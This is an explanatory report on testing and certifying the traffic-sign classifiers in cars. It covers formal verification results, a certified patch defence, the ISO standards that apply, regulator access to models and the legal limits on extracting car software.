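No other tool solved any of the 45 cases. The 36 counterexamples show that these networks are fragile, since even a change of 15 levels is only 6% of the brightness range. But the 45 results are far from independent, because the cases come from only nine combinations of image and network, and a counterexample for a small permitted change also counts for every larger one.

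The three networks are also unusual because they are binarised, meaning most of their values can only be +1 or −1. This saves memory and energy but makes verification hard. Size was not the main obstacle, because the largest network has about 1.8 million values, while α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for a general image classifier with 138 million. But some of those 18 cases allowed changes to only a single pixel, so they may have been much easier.

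Another benchmark in the competition used a detector for Chinese signs. Four tools solved all 39 cases, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for the other 28. The organisers had not yet received a description of these cases, so it is unclear how demanding the 11 proofs were. Still, the result shows that verification can work for some sign recognition networks.

An authority would also have to check the tools. In the main part of the competition, NeuralSAT came fourth but gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a proof is harder. Ladner and colleagues list independently checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but a chip rounds its numbers, so a proof about the mathematical network may not hold for the version in the car.

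### A guarantee against small stickers

Saxena and colleagues studied a guarantee that is closer to a problem on real signs. It holds for any square patch of up to 2.4% of the image, whatever the patch's position and content. The method, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the image with blank squares called masks. The 36 possible masks overlap so that at least one of them hides the patch completely, wherever it is.

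The defence first classifies the image with each mask in turn. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it adds a second mask to each masked image with a minority label. It returns a minority label only if that label stays the same with every second mask, and otherwise returns the majority label.

To certify an image, the tester runs the classifier on the clean picture with each mask alone and with every pair of masks, 666 versions in all. If every label is correct, no permitted patch can change the defence's answer. On a patched image, one of the masks hides the patch, and that version gets the correct label whatever second mask the program adds. A wrong label fails the same check, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.

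With ordinary training, the method certified 4.8% of 2,000 test images for the ResNet-50 and 1.7% for the smaller network. The masks often hid the digits, and speed limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits. For the smaller network, the method certified none of the 651 speed limit images. When Saxena and colleagues trained the networks on images with masks, the certified shares rose to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.5% for the smaller network.

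The new figure is not reported separately for speed limit signs, which matter most for ISA. If two masks hide the whole first digit of a 30, a person cannot tell it from an 80. A network that still gives the right answer may be relying on an accidental feature of the dataset, such as the background of a particular sign, which would not help on another road.

The defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary signs. The ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images was 99.2% with normal training and no defence, but 93.7% with the new training and the defence. On images with an adversarial patch, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 85.7%. If errors on clean and patched images matter equally, the defence reduces total errors only when more than about 38% of signs carry such a patch.

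This calculation uses single images, and a tracker could remove many of the additional errors. The experiment was also small, with one training run per setting, and it tested only digital patches. These patches targeted the undefended classifier, so a patch designed against the defence might lower the 85.7%, but it could not lower the 60.0% because the guarantee covers every permitted patch.

### Why a faded or covered sign falls outside

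Fading changes a sign slightly at almost every point. If it changes every colour value in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels by 0.2, the distance from the original is 11.1, far outside the radius of 1 in the earlier example. A black sticker of 5 by 5 pixels on a white background gives a distance of 8.7.

A maker can't solve this by aiming for a radius of 12 either. Turning the 3 of a 30 into an 8 might take only 15 pixels, a distance of 6.7, so a radius of 12 would also include a genuine 80 sign, which the classifier must not label as a 30. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a range large enough to contain a realistic change in the scene also contains many images that this change could never produce.

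They handle a change of viewpoint by varying the camera's position instead of individual pixels. Because a sign is flat, a formula can give every colour value after the camera has turned or moved, if the properties of the lens are known. The verification tool then only has to consider, for example, the possible values of one angle rather than thousands of independent pixels. The method assumes that nothing blocks part of the sign as the viewpoint changes. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool for rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts of the image.

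The same approach could work for fading if a formula described it well. Uniform loss of contrast is easy to describe, but real signs fade unevenly. Partial covering is even harder to describe, because leaves can have any shape. The guarantee against patches would apply to one small sticker, but not to a branch across a third of the sign. Tests with real worn signs remain the better evidence for such conditions.

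### What the engineering standards ask for

Three standards describe how makers should organise and document work on these problems. They are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the standards.

| Standard | Subject | Example for sign recognition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise although nothing is broken | The classifier misreads a faded 50 |
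| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The training images included too few faded signs |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity | Someone alters a sign to mislead the classifier |

Under ISO 21448, the maker identifies a function's limitations and the conditions that can trigger a hazard, tests known situations, searches for unknown ones, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the maker documents possible threats, rates their risks, sets protection goals and shows how it has met them. Makers often use ISO/SAE 21434 to support approval under UN Regulation 155.

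ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the most relevant document for a trained classifier. ISO's summary of the draft lists safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, measures to control failures, tools, testing, and the evidence for the safety argument. An authority with the developers' records on these topics could see whether they had considered worn signs and how many they had collected.

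ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 set no minimum recognition rate for signs and leave the criteria to the maker. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause called "Metrics, measurements and threshold design", which suggests that the maker designs its own thresholds here too. A fixed rate for signs would be too specific for a document that covers AI in nearly all kinds of road vehicles. Compliance with these standards therefore suggests that the maker followed a careful process, but does not show that the car recognises a particular share of faded signs.

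### Getting access from the maker or supplier

Under Regulation 2018/858, European market surveillance authorities can require access to software and algorithms they consider necessary for their checks. This gives them a legal basis for asking about the classifier, but it may be disputed whether "algorithms" includes the trained values or the training images. If only the supplier has the model, contracts may protect it as a trade secret, and the authority would need the supplier's cooperation or direct legal power over the supplier.

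Suppliers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy a leaked model, and an attacker could use it to design altered signs. But an authority does not need to take the model away to test it. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to limit the risk:

- The supplier keeps the model on its own servers, and the authority sends tests to run there.
- Inspectors work with the model at the supplier's site, under rules similar to those for its employees.
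- Contracts and laws impose confidentiality and prevent conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

In one variant that would suit sign recognition well, the authority develops its tests on a mock-up of the model, and the supplier then runs them on the real one. For a corruption test, the authority needs only the labels and scores. For a worst-case search it needs more information, and Casper and colleagues warn that some kinds of output could let someone reconstruct the model. They suggest a procedure for developers to object to particular requests.

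Logged confidence scores would give testers more information than the display without giving them the model. During the track test, the car would record the score for each label in each frame, and the testers would receive the log. If the car reads all seven muddy signs correctly, the display shows only seven successes. The log might show that the correct label was far ahead on five signs and barely ahead on two, which would be a good reason to test more muddy signs. After a software update, falling scores could reveal a problem before the car displays a wrong sign.

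A high score does not guarantee a correct label, and scores from two makers may not be comparable. The maker's software writes the log, so testers should check the log against their own recording of the display.

### Researchers who extract the software

A researcher without the maker's cooperation could try to read the classifier out of a car's computer. Unlike driving past signs, this often involves breaking a digital lock. In the United States, section 1201 of the copyright law generally prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) explains that the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions every three years.

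*Final Rule Issued in the US Copyright Office's Ninth Triennial Section 1201*, published by Mondaq, lists good-faith security research and the diagnosis, maintenance and repair of vehicles among the exemptions adopted in October 2024. The law firm Finnegan lists a new exemption for accessing, storing and sharing a vehicle's operational data, including diagnostic data. This exemption could help an owner obtain logs that the car already keeps, but it is less likely to cover the classifier, which is part of the software and not a record of the car's operation.

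The Copyright Office refused an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the office's Suzy Wilson said that the research fell outside the scope of section 1201 and that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research that does not concern security. Other laws against hacking may also apply.

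The purpose of a test could therefore decide whether extraction is legal. A study of signs altered by an attacker would probably count as security research. A study of whether the same classifier can read sun-faded signs would test reliability, so the exemption for security research may not cover it, although this study would probably help more drivers. Even if the exemption applies, a researcher who publishes the extracted model could still face copyright or trade secret claims.

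The European Union has no directly comparable exemption. Its software directive, 2009/24, lets lawful users observe and test a program while running it, but lets them reconstruct its code mainly to make other programs work with it. European researchers should get legal advice before extracting a classifier, and American researchers should check whether the exemptions have changed.

### Whether black-box tests are enough for an audit

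Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only try inputs and observe outputs will miss too much. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, and the auditor's choice of inputs can bias the result. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the system to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't examine components separately, so a failure reveals little about its cause or how to repair it. They conclude that audits should include access to the model and to information about its development, even if users will only have the finished product.

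Most of this applies to cars. For example, when C2 missed the altered stop signs in the tests by Wang and colleagues, the log of a single drive might have shown which step failed.

The argument that there are too many possible inputs to test is weaker if testers only want to measure average performance, because a random sample of signs is enough for that. Access to the model is a great advantage mainly for finding rare failures that an attacker could deliberately look for.

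*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box tests. It considers them the minimum for an informative audit because they provide concrete evidence about the system and show how it would behave in practice. They also work for any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper adds that AI systems are easy to query repeatedly, which is true of a chatbot but less so of a car, where each query can mean another drive.

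Another reason to test the finished product is that the driver depends on the whole car, not just the classifier. An audit of the classifier alone could wrongly pass a car like the Tesla in Brussels, which read a 30 and then displayed 50, and could wrongly fail a car whose tracker makes up for misread frames.

An authority that can run only one kind of test should therefore test the whole car. But access to the classifier could help it choose which signs to use in road tests. A search on the classifier could find ten signs among millions of images that the car might misread, and the testers could then drive past those ten. If the car misread them, the authority would have found a failure that random driving would probably have missed. If the car displayed the right limit every time, the authority would know that other parts of the system had compensated for the classifier's errors under those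 conditions, and could repeat the drives after the next update.
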